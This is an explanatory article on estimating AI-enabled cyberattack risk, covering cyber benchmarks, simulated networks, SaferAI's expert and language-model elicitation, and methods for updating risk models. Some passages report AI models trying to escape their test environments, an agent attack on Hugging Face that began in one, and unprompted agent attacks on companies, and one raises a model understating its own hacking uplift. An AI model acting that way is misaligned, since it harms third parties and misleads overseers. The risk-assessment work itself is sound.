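### Harder tests and simulated networks

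Several of the harder benchmarks that could replace a saturated one are nearly saturated themselves. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) collected the best published scores as of August. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 93% on CVE-Bench and 83.6% on CyberGym, and both it and Claude Opus 5 had scored about 70% on ExploitBench. Only ExploitGym left much room for improvement, with a best score of 25% when the system had two hours and 35% when it had six.

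David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. He sells a kind of security testing, so he has an interest in calling the public tests useless, but the published scores largely support him. He wants tests that resemble real company systems and measure how much effort an attack takes.

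AISI already tests AI agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. An agent has to find its own way through the network, as an attacker would, instead of solving separate puzzles. Cyber ranges could fill a gap for SaferAI, which had no good test of spreading through a network. They can also produce a probability for each step of an attack. Suppose an agent attacks a simulated company 20 times, gets in 16 times, and spreads to other computers in eight of those 16 runs. Its success rates are 80% for getting in and 50% for spreading once inside, so nobody has to translate a puzzle score into a probability. An expert would still have to judge how closely the simulated company resembles real ones.

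At the moment, the main difference is that the simulated companies don't defend themselves. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and lack security tools that real networks often have, and an agent loses nothing by setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also expects undefended ranges to saturate, meaning they will stop separating the strongest systems, and plans to add defenders. *Cochise* (2026) tested two AI models on a public simulation of a badly maintained Windows network, and each took over the whole network in three runs out of five.

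Defenders would make the test harder, but they would also make scores difficult to compare over time. If the defender is an AI system that improves with every release, an attacker's score can fall even though the attacker's ability hasn't changed. SaferAI avoided AI graders for a similar reason. Testers could keep one version of the defender unchanged and run a current one beside it. Scores against the unchanged version would show how attackers are improving, and scores against the current one would be closer to the success rate required for the risk model.

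Realistic tests are also dangerous because the agents may escape. Slater told Axios that models now try to break out of their test environments, and the attack on Hugging Face began in one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that cyber benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to think that AI models could carry out an attack like this one, which used at least three previously unknown flaws. The tests had measured ability reasonably well, but a test score can't show how often agents will attack someone without being asked, however hard the test is.

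### Experiments with people

Uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI, can measure a risk factor more directly because no expert has to guess what a puzzle score means for a human attacker. Their results also reflect practical obstacles, such as people misunderstanding the AI's advice.

Experiments are far more affordable when they study one step of an attack at a time, because they need fewer participants. With the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,050 people in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 8% in the success rate of a whole attack. They would need only about 65 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 64% in the success rate of a single step, spreading through a network.

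Some experiments can't be run, whatever the budget. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit a state's best hackers and have them spy on a defence company with and without AI. Results from the experiments that can be run date quickly. A randomised biology trial published in 2026, for instance, used AI models from mid-2025.

An outdated study can still correct a mapping. Suppose the invented mapping gives a 57% chance of spreading for some system, and an experiment with that system finds 48%. The experts probably overestimated the chance at that level, and perhaps at neighbouring levels too, so the analyst can lower that part of the curve. When the next system comes out, the analyst again needs only its test score to read an estimate off the curve, which now includes at least one measured point.

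### Joining old tests to new ones

When analysts replace a benchmark, they normally have to map scores to the risk estimate again, because 80% on the new test has no fixed relation to 80% on the old one. They can connect the two tests by using the scores of AI systems tested on both. Epoch AI does this for many benchmarks at once in its Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own internal version of the index.

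The method comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. It gives every AI system an ability, C, and every test a difficulty, D, and assumes that they determine the score:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (C − D)

Here s is the share of tasks that the system solves, and a describes how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero at a score of 50% and keeps growing as the score approaches 100%. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the scores together.

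A small invented case shows how this works, with a set to 1 for both tests and the old test's difficulty set to zero:

| System | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 4 |
| D | Not taken | 88% | 5 |

Systems A and B took both tests. Their log-odds were 0 and 2 on the old test and about −3 and −1 on the new one, so the new test is about three units harder. System C has log-odds of 1 on the new test, and adding the three units gives an ability of 4. By the same calculation, D has an ability of 5. On the old test, C and D would have scored about 98% and 99%, a difference of less than one task out of 40, but they are one unit apart on the joined scale.

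Linking an old test to a new one requires systems that score well away from 0% and 100% on both. A system with full marks on the old test could have any ability above a certain level, so its results can't show how much harder the new test is. It is best to run the new test before the old one saturates, because after that testers have to go back to older AI systems, which their developers may have withdrawn.

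An analyst can use a joined scale to measure how able a new system is, but the experts still haven't said what that ability means for an attack. In the invented mapping, the chance of spreading rose by 14 points between tasks 20 and 30, and by six between tasks 30 and 40. For a system one level higher, the chance would be 84% if the first trend continued and 76% if the second did. An analyst can use either figure as a stopgap, but only a new round of questions or an experiment can show which is more accurate.

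Murray and colleagues plan to explore scales that combine several benchmarks into one measure of ability. Such scales would also let them use more than one test per risk factor without multiplying the questions for the experts.

All of this assumes that a single ability underlies both tests. If it does, every test should rank AI systems in the same order, apart from chance variation. The assumption has worked fairly well because AI skills have tended to improve together, but it could fail under a new paradigm. Suppose a developer trains system E intensively on long tasks like those in the new test, and E scores 73% there but only 50% on the old test. Its ability is 4 according to the new test and 0 according to the old one. A joined scale might place E at 2, which would predict 27% on the new test and 88% on the old, both far from its actual scores. An analyst who used the joined score would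 underestimate how well E would do at attack steps that depend on the new skill and overestimate how well it would do at those that depend on the old one.

This already seems to be happening in cybersecurity. *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*, a newsletter article from Resilient Cyber, reports a finding by the security company AISLE that the ranking of AI models changes completely from one security task to another. AISLE concludes that the system built around a model matters more than the model. The company builds such systems and so has an interest in that conclusion, but it fits with what SaferAI's experts said about reinforcement learning.

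Analysts can check for a broken link by running each new kind of system on both tests. Scores from systems A and B place the new test three units above the old one in difficulty, while system E's scores place it one unit below. Chance could explain a small disagreement, but a four-unit gap means the tests are measuring different things, and the analyst should keep a separate scale for each. If E had scored 100% on the old test, analysts could not have made this comparison, so testers need to introduce each new benchmark before the previous one saturates.

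## Filling in the numbers: experts, language models and simulation

Nobody keeps a register of ransomware gangs or counts failed attacks, so most numbers in a risk model come from scattered records and expert judgement. In SaferAI's most fully documented scenario, ransomware attacks on companies with annual revenues of $10 million to $50 million, even the estimates for attacks without AI are rough.

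To estimate how many groups carry out such attacks, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 "affiliates", gangs and individuals who attack companies with ransomware that someone else supplies. They assumed that some 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size. Of those, they assumed that 40% both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of the groups still left got in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups.

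The team used 40% for encryption combined with theft because it was the most directly usable figure they had found. Other sources report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of the gangs involved no longer encrypt anything. If the right figure were 83%, there would be 19 groups and the baseline risk would double. The team's range of 1 to 40 groups allows for an error of that size.

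They estimated the number of attempts in three ways. Ten people probably have time for about 150 attacks a year. Working backwards from known successes gives 350, and a gang that wants one ransom payment a month would need about 400. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to the first method. With a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the baseline risk is:

10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

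Murray and colleagues warn that experts who check such a baseline may stay too close to its numbers because they see the finished model first.

### The IDEA procedure

There are no records of how much future AI systems will help attackers, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate this using a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). IDEA is a version of the Delphi method, a 1950s technique for questioning experts in several rounds.

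Each expert first studies the question and answers alone, so nobody can follow the most confident person. The experts then compare answers and discuss their reasons. They then answer again in private, and the analysts combine these second answers.

For every question, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between those two values. The percentage affects how much uncertainty the range implies. For example, two experts might both put a step's chance of success between 40% and 70%, one with 90% confidence and the other with only 50%. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the second expert's curve is about 2.4 times as wide. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the errors people make when asked for a range at a set level, such as 90%.

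SaferAI first tried the procedure in a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one benchmark to one risk factor. The full study covered ten factors of the small-company ransomware scenario, at five levels of AI ability each. Every expert therefore had to give 50 sets of estimates, with reasons, twice. To save time, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

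The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Between the rounds they met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Nine volunteers are a small sample, and the other 34 experts might have answered differently.

### From ranges to a distribution of losses

The analysts turn each expert's range into a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely each value is. For a probability they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For a quantity with no natural ceiling, such as the number of gangs, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution. If its minimum is a, its most likely value m and its maximum b, its mean is:

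(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's curve for the number of gangs has a minimum of 2, a peak at 10 (the best guess) and a maximum of 48. The mean is 15, which is 50% higher than the best guess, because the maximum is much further from the peak than the minimum is. If a risk model multiplied four independent factors like this one, the true mean would be about five times the product of the four best guesses, so an analyst who multiplied best guesses would miss most of the expected loss.

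Monte Carlo simulation avoids this mistake. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values to get one possible annual loss. SaferAI repeated this 100,000 times for the ransomware scenario. The average of the results is the expected loss, and the 95th percentile is the value that 95% of them fall below.

### When errors move together

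SaferAI takes all the factors in a draw from the same expert because an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert gives each of two steps a 0.1 probability of success, another gives each 0.9, and the two experts are equally likely to be right. The probability that both steps succeed is 0.01 if the first expert is right and 0.81 if the second is, which averages to 0.41.

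If the computer picked an expert separately for each step, the average would be only 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. The general rule is:

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

Covariance measures how much two values rise and fall together. Here it is 0.16, which accounts for the whole gap. The gap grows quickly with the number of steps. For an attack with five such steps, the average is about 3% if the steps vary independently and 30% if they rise and fall together.

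A new paradigm could easily make it a mistake to treat the steps of an attack as independent. If AI agents turn out to be much more useful to criminals than tests suggest, they will probably help with most steps, and an analyst who assumes independence will underestimate the risk. Analysts could also overestimate it, because more attacks may lead companies to improve their defences, so that the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. If one of two steps had a 0.9 probability of success whenever the other had 0.1, and each was equally likely to be the easier one, both would succeed only 9% of the time. Assuming independence would then give an estimate almost three times too high.

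SaferAI's sampling accounts for disagreement between experts but not for errors that one expert repeats across factors, because it draws each factor independently from that expert's curves. Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, calls this independence a limiting assumption in the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online summary of the work. The team could use copulas, functions that make high values of one factor more likely to occur with high values of another. But somebody would have to estimate how strongly each pair of factors is linked, and ten factors have 45 pairs. Krys isn't sure that copulas would help if the experts estimated the links badly.

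It may be easier to ask the experts for two versions of each estimate, one assuming AI helps criminals about as much as tests suggest and one assuming it helps them far more. This would raise the number of questions from 50 to 100, but most people would probably find the extra 50 easier than 45 questions about correlations.

Dependence between scenarios matters too. Suppose each of nine scenarios has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss in a given year. The expected loss is $900 million whether or not the scenarios are linked. But the chance of losing the full $9 billion is one in a billion if they are independent and one in ten if a single cause triggers them all. A regulator worried about catastrophes needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

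### Where the nine experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. A step that succeeds 60% of the time can improve by two-thirds at most, whereas the number of gangs could double or grow tenfold.

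The experts also had substantive reasons to disagree. Some pointed out that the main obstacle to becoming a ransomware affiliate isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for instance, required a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage without a partner by using old, freely available ransomware code, but victims may not take an unknown gang's threats seriously. AI could increase the number of attempts by doing much of the slow technical work, but gangs may not want to attack more often if this draws police attention.

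These arguments are about how criminals organise themselves, and a higher benchmark score won't settle them. But if the reasons for an estimate are written down, people can tell when it needs to be reviewed. For example, the argument about deposits would be much weaker if criminals no longer needed a ransomware supplier.

Murray and colleagues also examined whether the experts knew when to be uncertain. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 means the ranges always widened with distance from the group and 0 means there was no relationship. The experts averaged 0.38, with individual scores from 0.08 to 0.8. A low score suggests that some of the ranges are a poor guide to how reliable the estimate is, but it doesn't prove that the expert was wrong, since the whole group may be far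 from the truth.

Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. An analyst can find such answers and ask about them if the experts are still available.

### Language models as estimators

If nine experts each give 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds, they produce 900 sets for one scenario. Nine scenarios of that size would require about 8,100 sets from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and SaferAI would need more whenever it changed the scenarios or the tests. It therefore also had Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the factors.

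The researchers wrote descriptions of five imaginary experts, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, and had the model answer as each one. For each factor, they gave the model the baseline numbers, took it through the steps of the benchmark task and asked for a range as well as a best guess. A second round didn't noticeably improve the estimates, so they used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

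The team could compare the language model with the nine human experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the model's estimates differed from the experts' by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the model's estimates were often lower, in some cases by 70%. Because the factors are multiplied together, the gap in total risk was larger still. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase total risk were much higher than the model's, in some comparisons over ten times as high.

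The language model's uncertainty also differed from the human experts'. Their results included more extreme losses as AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has seen what such systems can do, but the model's results showed no such pattern. The model's five imaginary experts also agreed with one another more than the nine real ones did.

It sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, although a system that can solve harder tasks can also solve all the easier ones. The table shows its most likely values for some of the factors in the ransomware scenario.

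| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Victim's recovery costs | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

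The estimated chances of running malicious code and of receiving a ransom are both slightly lower with the stronger AI. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model's estimates may have reflected how relevant each benchmark task looked, and may also have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their own ranking did.

### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Human experts estimated only the small-company ransomware scenario, so the results for the other eight rely on the language model.

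Phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase from 2025 AI. The language model's explanations included AI's ability to write personal-sounding emails and gather information about recipients. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

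The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. In the ransomware pair, the number of groups attacking small companies rose with AI, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. In the infrastructure pair, more attackers went after large facilities with AI, but successful attacks on them rose less than successful attacks on small ones.

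Estimated risk fell with 2025 AI in two scenarios: ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. According to the language model's explanations, today's AI tools would create extra work for skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them. This is possible, but part of the decrease occurred because the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the mean.

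The earlier example with 2, 10 and 48 gangs shows how this happens. Suppose the estimate with AI has a minimum of 8, a best guess of 11 and a maximum of 14. The best guess rises from 10 to 11, but the mean falls from 15 to 11. An analyst who compared the means would conclude that AI reduces the number of gangs by more than a quarter. The same effect could have hidden part of the increase in the other scenarios, so the count of "seven out of nine" may be too low.

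For ransomware attacks on small companies, the language model's estimates give a most likely annual loss of $103 million with the AI of 2025, and a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the most likely loss is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a product of best guesses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. Multiplying the language model's most likely values for each factor in the same way as the baseline gives about $260 million, or 2.5 times the baseline.

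Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. That seems right, because an error that affects both sides of a comparison largely cancels out. Errors in the ranges don't cancel this way if people supply the baseline and a language model supplies the rest.

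### The circularity objection

Using a language model to estimate the dangers of language models is circular. SaferAI's study was unusually circular because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates and had also achieved the Cybench score that represented the best AI of late 2025. In effect, the model was estimating how much its own hacking ability would help criminals. If its training leads it to understate that help, the risk estimate will be too low, and a developer who wants to release the model has little reason to object.

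The five imaginary experts don't solve this, since they all come from the same model and probably share its errors. If n estimates each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If each pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.8, five estimates give only about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. A thousand would give as much as 1.25, so adding more imaginary experts hardly helps.

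Matching human experts doesn't prove that a language model's estimates are correct either, because the model may have learned the same published opinions that the experts rely on. The model may also have little relevant information when a new paradigm appears after its training data ends, which is when analysts most want a quick update.

SaferAI replies that a language model would be useful even if it only matched people, because analysts could get far more estimates, far sooner. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) provides some support for this. Its language-model panels gave answers similar to those of human panels, in minutes instead of months. The paper also cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

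Murray and colleagues propose testing language models on questions with known answers and trying more varied personas and prompts. An analyst could also use models from several developers, which should make their errors less similar. Another easy check is to ask the model to estimate the case without AI. If it can't reproduce the baseline range, the analyst shouldn't compare its other estimates with that baseline.

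In the ransomware scenario, the language model and the experts mostly agreed on the six factors that were probabilities but not on the four that were quantities. This suggests that the model could estimate the probabilities and people only the quantities. Each expert would then give 20 sets of estimates per round instead of 50. But this comparison covers only one scenario, so analysts should first check that the pattern holds in others.

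### Asking for a risk if AI reaches a certain level

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute used a simpler design for biological risks. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the total risk without dividing an attack into steps. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% under the assumption that language models had gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

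The experts expected these abilities to appear in 2030 at the earliest. But when the institute presented the results in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, it also reported new research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicating that AI systems already had some of them, about five years earlier than the experts had expected.

The experts' risk estimates could still be right, because they were conditional on the abilities and not on a date. Suppose all the abilities had arrived in 2025. An analyst who relied on the expected date would use 0.3% a year until 2030, or about 1.5% over five years. Using the conditional estimate from the start gives about 7%. The analyst can make this correction without asking the experts again.

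A single combined estimate would be harder to correct. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will have the abilities next year. The combined risk for that year is then:

(10% × 1.5%) + (90% × 0.3%) = 0.42%

If the abilities arrive, someone who has only the 0.42% figure can't work out that it should become 1.5%.

The conditions in the biorisk study are much coarser than SaferAI's five levels, though. Once AI systems meet them all, the estimate stays at 1.5% even if later systems are far more capable. The experts' estimates also depended on safeguards, dropping almost to the original level when the researchers asked about measures such as protections in AI systems and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. An analyst therefore has to know what AI systems can do and which safeguards are in place before choosing a figure.

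In MIT's 2026 panel, 272 experts gave five-year probabilities for 24 risks. This helps people compare cyberattacks, for example, with other dangers, which they couldn't do using the far narrower SaferAI and biorisk studies. But a probability for a fixed period depends partly on how fast the experts expect AI to improve. If progress is faster than they expected, the estimate goes out of date, and it isn't clear by how much.

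A five-year figure also doesn't show when the risk is highest. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year if the risk is constant, but if AI keeps improving, the first year could be much safer than the fifth. Dividing by five would then overstate the risk in the first year and understate it in the fifth.

Averaging estimates from 272 experts reduces the effect of individual mistakes but not shared ones. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, going from nine experts to 272 reduces the variance of the average by only about a fifth. In the biorisk study, both the experts and the general forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and a larger panel of similar people would probably have made the same mistake.

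## Revising an estimate when the technology changes

The 2025 biorisk study remained useful even though its experts misjudged how soon AI abilities would arrive, because the researchers had written down which abilities the higher estimate depended on. Many assumptions in a risk model are never written down, so a year later it may be hard to work out why a step was given a 40% chance of success, or what would make that figure wrong.

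Jackson and colleagues propose, in their workshop paper, a system that tracks the assumptions behind every risk factor, along with the evidence for each one and the analysts' confidence in it. When new information arrives, whoever maintains the risk model can check which assumptions it may have invalidated. It also helps to write down in advance what observation would overturn each assumption. For the extortion example, three rows of such a register might look like this:

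| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group makes 20 attempts a year | Security companies' reports on six groups | Low | Seized records show a group making hundreds of attempts |
| Groups that get into a network spread through it 64% of the time | An AI test score and expert estimates | Medium | A new AI system solves much harder tasks |
| Each success costs the victim $2 million | Three years of insurance claims | High | Groups start locking files as well as stealing them |

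An assumption held with high confidence may still not last. The insurance claims may be excellent evidence of what data theft costs, but they would become a poor guide within weeks if the groups changed their methods.

The register also needs rows for assumptions that have no number, such as "a person decides to launch every attack". In early 2026, an analyst might have been highly confident in this assumption and written that an unprompted attack by AI agents on an outside company would overturn it. The Hugging Face attack in July would then have invalidated a specific row, and the analyst would have known that the formula itself needed revising.

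Workshop participants suggested several ways to learn that an assumption has failed, including threat-intelligence reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models. AI companies hold many of those logs, so an outside analyst can write a very good register of assumptions and still be unable to tell when one of them has become false.

### Events and the calendar

The workshop participants didn't agree on how often analysts should update a risk model. They generally agreed that substantive changes in the evidence should trigger updates, and that a fixed schedule is not enough on its own. Jackson and colleagues list four plausible triggers:

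- A developer releases a significantly more capable AI model.
- Someone documents a new kind of attack campaign.
- A new capability evaluation produces results.
- A core assumption of the risk model turns out to be false.

If analysts revised estimates only once a year, an estimate from January could stay in use until the following January even if a system released in February made it obsolete. In a year when the technology barely changed, they would repeat weeks of work unnecessarily.

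Revising an estimate only after specific events can miss slow changes. If attackers' success rate grows by 3% a month, no single month's increase looks large enough to prompt a revision, yet after a year the rate is 43% higher. It is therefore useful to also review the estimate on a fixed schedule.

The trigger "significantly more capable" is also as vague as the wording of many capability thresholds. Analysts who have a mapping from test scores to risk can make it exact. For example, they could agree to revise whenever a new score changes estimated losses by more than a quarter. In the earlier invented mapping, a system that solves task 30 instead of task 20 raises the chance of spreading from 50% to 64%. Estimated losses rise by 28%, which would trigger a revision. Going from task 30 to task 40 raises them by only 9%, which would not trigger one.

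The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to set out evaluation triggers in a safety framework before they release a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter evaluations at the trigger points, complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitor it afterwards. They must also repeat the full assessment before they update their Model Report, the document that sets out the model's risks. This prevents careless updates, but it also makes each update expensive, which gives developers a reason to decide that a change is too small to need one.

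Companies that write their own rules can leave themselves more discretion. Google DeepMind promises to update its Frontier Safety Framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy "has been materially undermined". But its safety cases and safeguards "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) welcomes the monitoring but calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary. A company can also replace its own commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around regular planning documents and Risk Reports.

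### How much old data should count

Once analysts decide to revise an estimate, they have to choose what to do with records from before the change. Suppose there were four incidents in two years with the old AI systems, and then six in the six months since a new kind of system came into use. If w is the weight of the old data, the estimated rate is:

incidents per year = (w × old incidents + new incidents) ÷ (w × old years + new years)

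| Treatment of old data | Calculation | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Count it fully (w = 1) | 10 ÷ 2.5 | 4 |
| Count it at one quarter (w = 0.25) | 7 ÷ 1 | 7 |
| Discard it (w = 0) | 6 ÷ 0.5 | 12 |

If each incident costs $5 million, the estimated losses are $20 million, $35 million or $60 million a year. With a limit of $50 million, whether the developer passes depends on the weight. Analysts should therefore choose the weight before calculating the result, or publish the results for several weights.

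Statisticians call this kind of discounting a power prior, because they raise the probability of the old data to the power w before combining it with the new data. For incident counts, this means that each old incident counts as a fraction w of an incident, and each old year as the same fraction of a year, as the table shows.

Discarding the old data leaves only six incidents in half a year, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 4 to 26 a year. Counting the old data at one quarter weight narrows the range to between 3 and 14, and counting it fully narrows it to between 2 and 7. But the narrowest range is probably the worst, because it assumes the rate never changed. If that were true, there would be only about a 0.6% chance of at least six of the ten incidents falling in the new period, which makes up a fifth of the total time.

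The yearly rate of reported incidents rose from 2 to 12, so something has probably changed, but each use may be no more dangerous than before. If people now use these systems six times as much, the rate per use is the same. People may also have become more likely to report incidents.

Analysts can at least choose a separate weight for the old data on each risk factor, although no formula can supply the right weights when there is so little data. If AI agents take over criminals' routine work, old records of how many attempts a group makes are almost worthless, but old insurance claims may still be a quite accurate guide to what a stolen database costs. A single discount for all the old data would give too much weight to the attempt records and too little to the claims.

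### Finding out when a change happened

In this example, the analyst knew when the new systems came into use. But attackers may not reveal when they start using a new kind of AI, which may be months after its release. Analysts can then use change-point detection, which searches the record for the date when the rate most likely changed. For each possible date, they compare how well a single rate explains the record with how well two rates do, one before that date and one after.

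If the rate rose from 2 to 12 a year at the two-year mark, the record is about 46 times as probable as it would be under a constant rate of 4 a year. Some advantage is inevitable, because two adjustable rates always fit at least as well as one. An analyst who tries many dates is also more likely to find one that fits by coincidence, and so should demand stronger evidence than one who knew the date beforehand.

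Analysts who monitor incidents have to balance false alarms against delays. Suppose the old rate is 2 incidents a year and they raise the alarm whenever three or more occur in one quarter. If the rate hasn't changed, there is a 1.4% chance of a false alarm in any one quarter and a 13% chance of at least one false alarm over ten quarters. If the rate has jumped to 12 a year, they have a 58% chance of raising the alarm in the first quarter. So even a sixfold increase would often go unnoticed for three months, which is about as long as some AI models remain the best available.

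Catastrophes are too rare for analysts to detect a change in risk by counting them. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, decades would probably still pass before the first one. Analysts would have to look for changes in something more frequent, such as near misses, or rely on tests of the AI systems.

Neither discounting nor change-point detection can fix a risk model with the wrong structure. Suppose criminals caused two of the six new incidents, and AI agents that nobody had told to attack caused the other four. The estimate of 12 a year is correct for now, with 4 from criminals and 8 from agents. Then the number of agents doubles while the number of criminal groups stays the same. The true rate rises to 20, but a formula that multiplies groups by attempts still gives 12 because it leaves out the number of agents.

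### Keeping several risk models

Analysts often can't tell in advance which model structure will fail, so they may do better to maintain several. Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that the field will probably need more than one risk model, partly because people want answers to different questions. A model used to judge whether a system has crossed a risk threshold has to be most accurate near that threshold, while a model used to choose safeguards has to represent how they reduce harm.

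Several models of the same risk can also be combined. In Bayesian model averaging, analysts weight each model by how well it predicted what happened:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the model gave to the outcome

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the analysts scale the new weights so that they add up to 100%. Suppose model A includes only human attackers and forecasts two incidents in the next six months, while model B also includes AI agents and forecasts five. The analysts start with equal weights, and six incidents occur. The probability of this outcome was 1.2% under model A and 14.6% under model B, so B's weight rises to 92%. The combined forecast for the following six months is 4.8 incidents.

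Jackson and colleagues note that climate scientists and epidemiologists also use this method, and that in weather forecasting it has produced well-calibrated probabilities with narrower ranges than the unweighted forecasts. But weather forecasters can check a prediction every day, while AI analysts will need a long time to learn which model deserves more weight if they get only one figure for losses each year. An ordinary result also gives little evidence about which model is better. If three incidents had occurred instead of six, the weights would be 56% for model A and 44% for model B.

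A fundamental change in the technology makes a model's good record misleading. Suppose model A had predicted incidents accurately for years before agents existed, and its weight had reached 99%. After the six incidents, its weight would still be 89%, and the combined forecast would remain close to the old one. Analysts can discount a model's record in the same way as old data. Taking the square root of the 99-to-1 odds reduces them to about 10 to 1, and the six incidents then raise model B's weight to 55%.

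The weights always add up to 100%, even when every model is wrong. If neither A nor B includes a third route to harm, averaging them won't reveal it. It therefore helps to choose models that are likely to make different mistakes. For example, an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many attackers and defenders react to one another, could represent feedback that is difficult to include in a fixed chain of steps.

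For catastrophic risks, there is usually no record to use for weighting the models. Analysts can start with equal weights, but the average may not be very informative. If three models estimate yearly losses of $40 million, $160 million and $600 million, the average is $267 million, which mostly reflects the highest estimate. Reporting all three and explaining why they differ is more honest. If only the $600 million model includes unprompted attacks by agents, for example, finding out how often such attacks happen would help settle the estimate more than refining the other numbers.

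How to use the three figures depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people who enforce a risk limit may need conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. With a limit of $100 million, a cautious regulator would use the $600 million estimate. People choosing between safeguards need less agreement among the models. If faster software repairs prevent more losses than better email filters in all three models, a company can start with the repairs without knowing which total is right. However, agreement is only weak evidence if the models rely on the same experts and tests.

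### Safety cases that change with the system

Analysts could also keep updating the argument for a system's safety as results come in. In safety-critical industries, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers maintain such an argument, called a safety case, from the start of development until they take the system out of service. This practice was still largely undeveloped for advanced AI when *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a case after deployment as a research question. Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for AI the same year, and others have since worked on the details.

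*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats every new model version, round of training, tool or change to the harness as potentially invalidating the old evidence. Developers can respond by comparing the new version with the previous one, using repeated tests and incident trends. They date each piece of evidence and link it to the version it came from, so they can see which parts of the argument rest on a system they no longer run.

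Revising an estimate takes less work than starting again, but comparing each version only with the one before it lets small increases in risk accumulate. If a developer accepts any version that is at most 5% riskier than its predecessor, the system could be 63% riskier than the original after ten updates. Comparing every version with a fixed reference version as well would prevent this.

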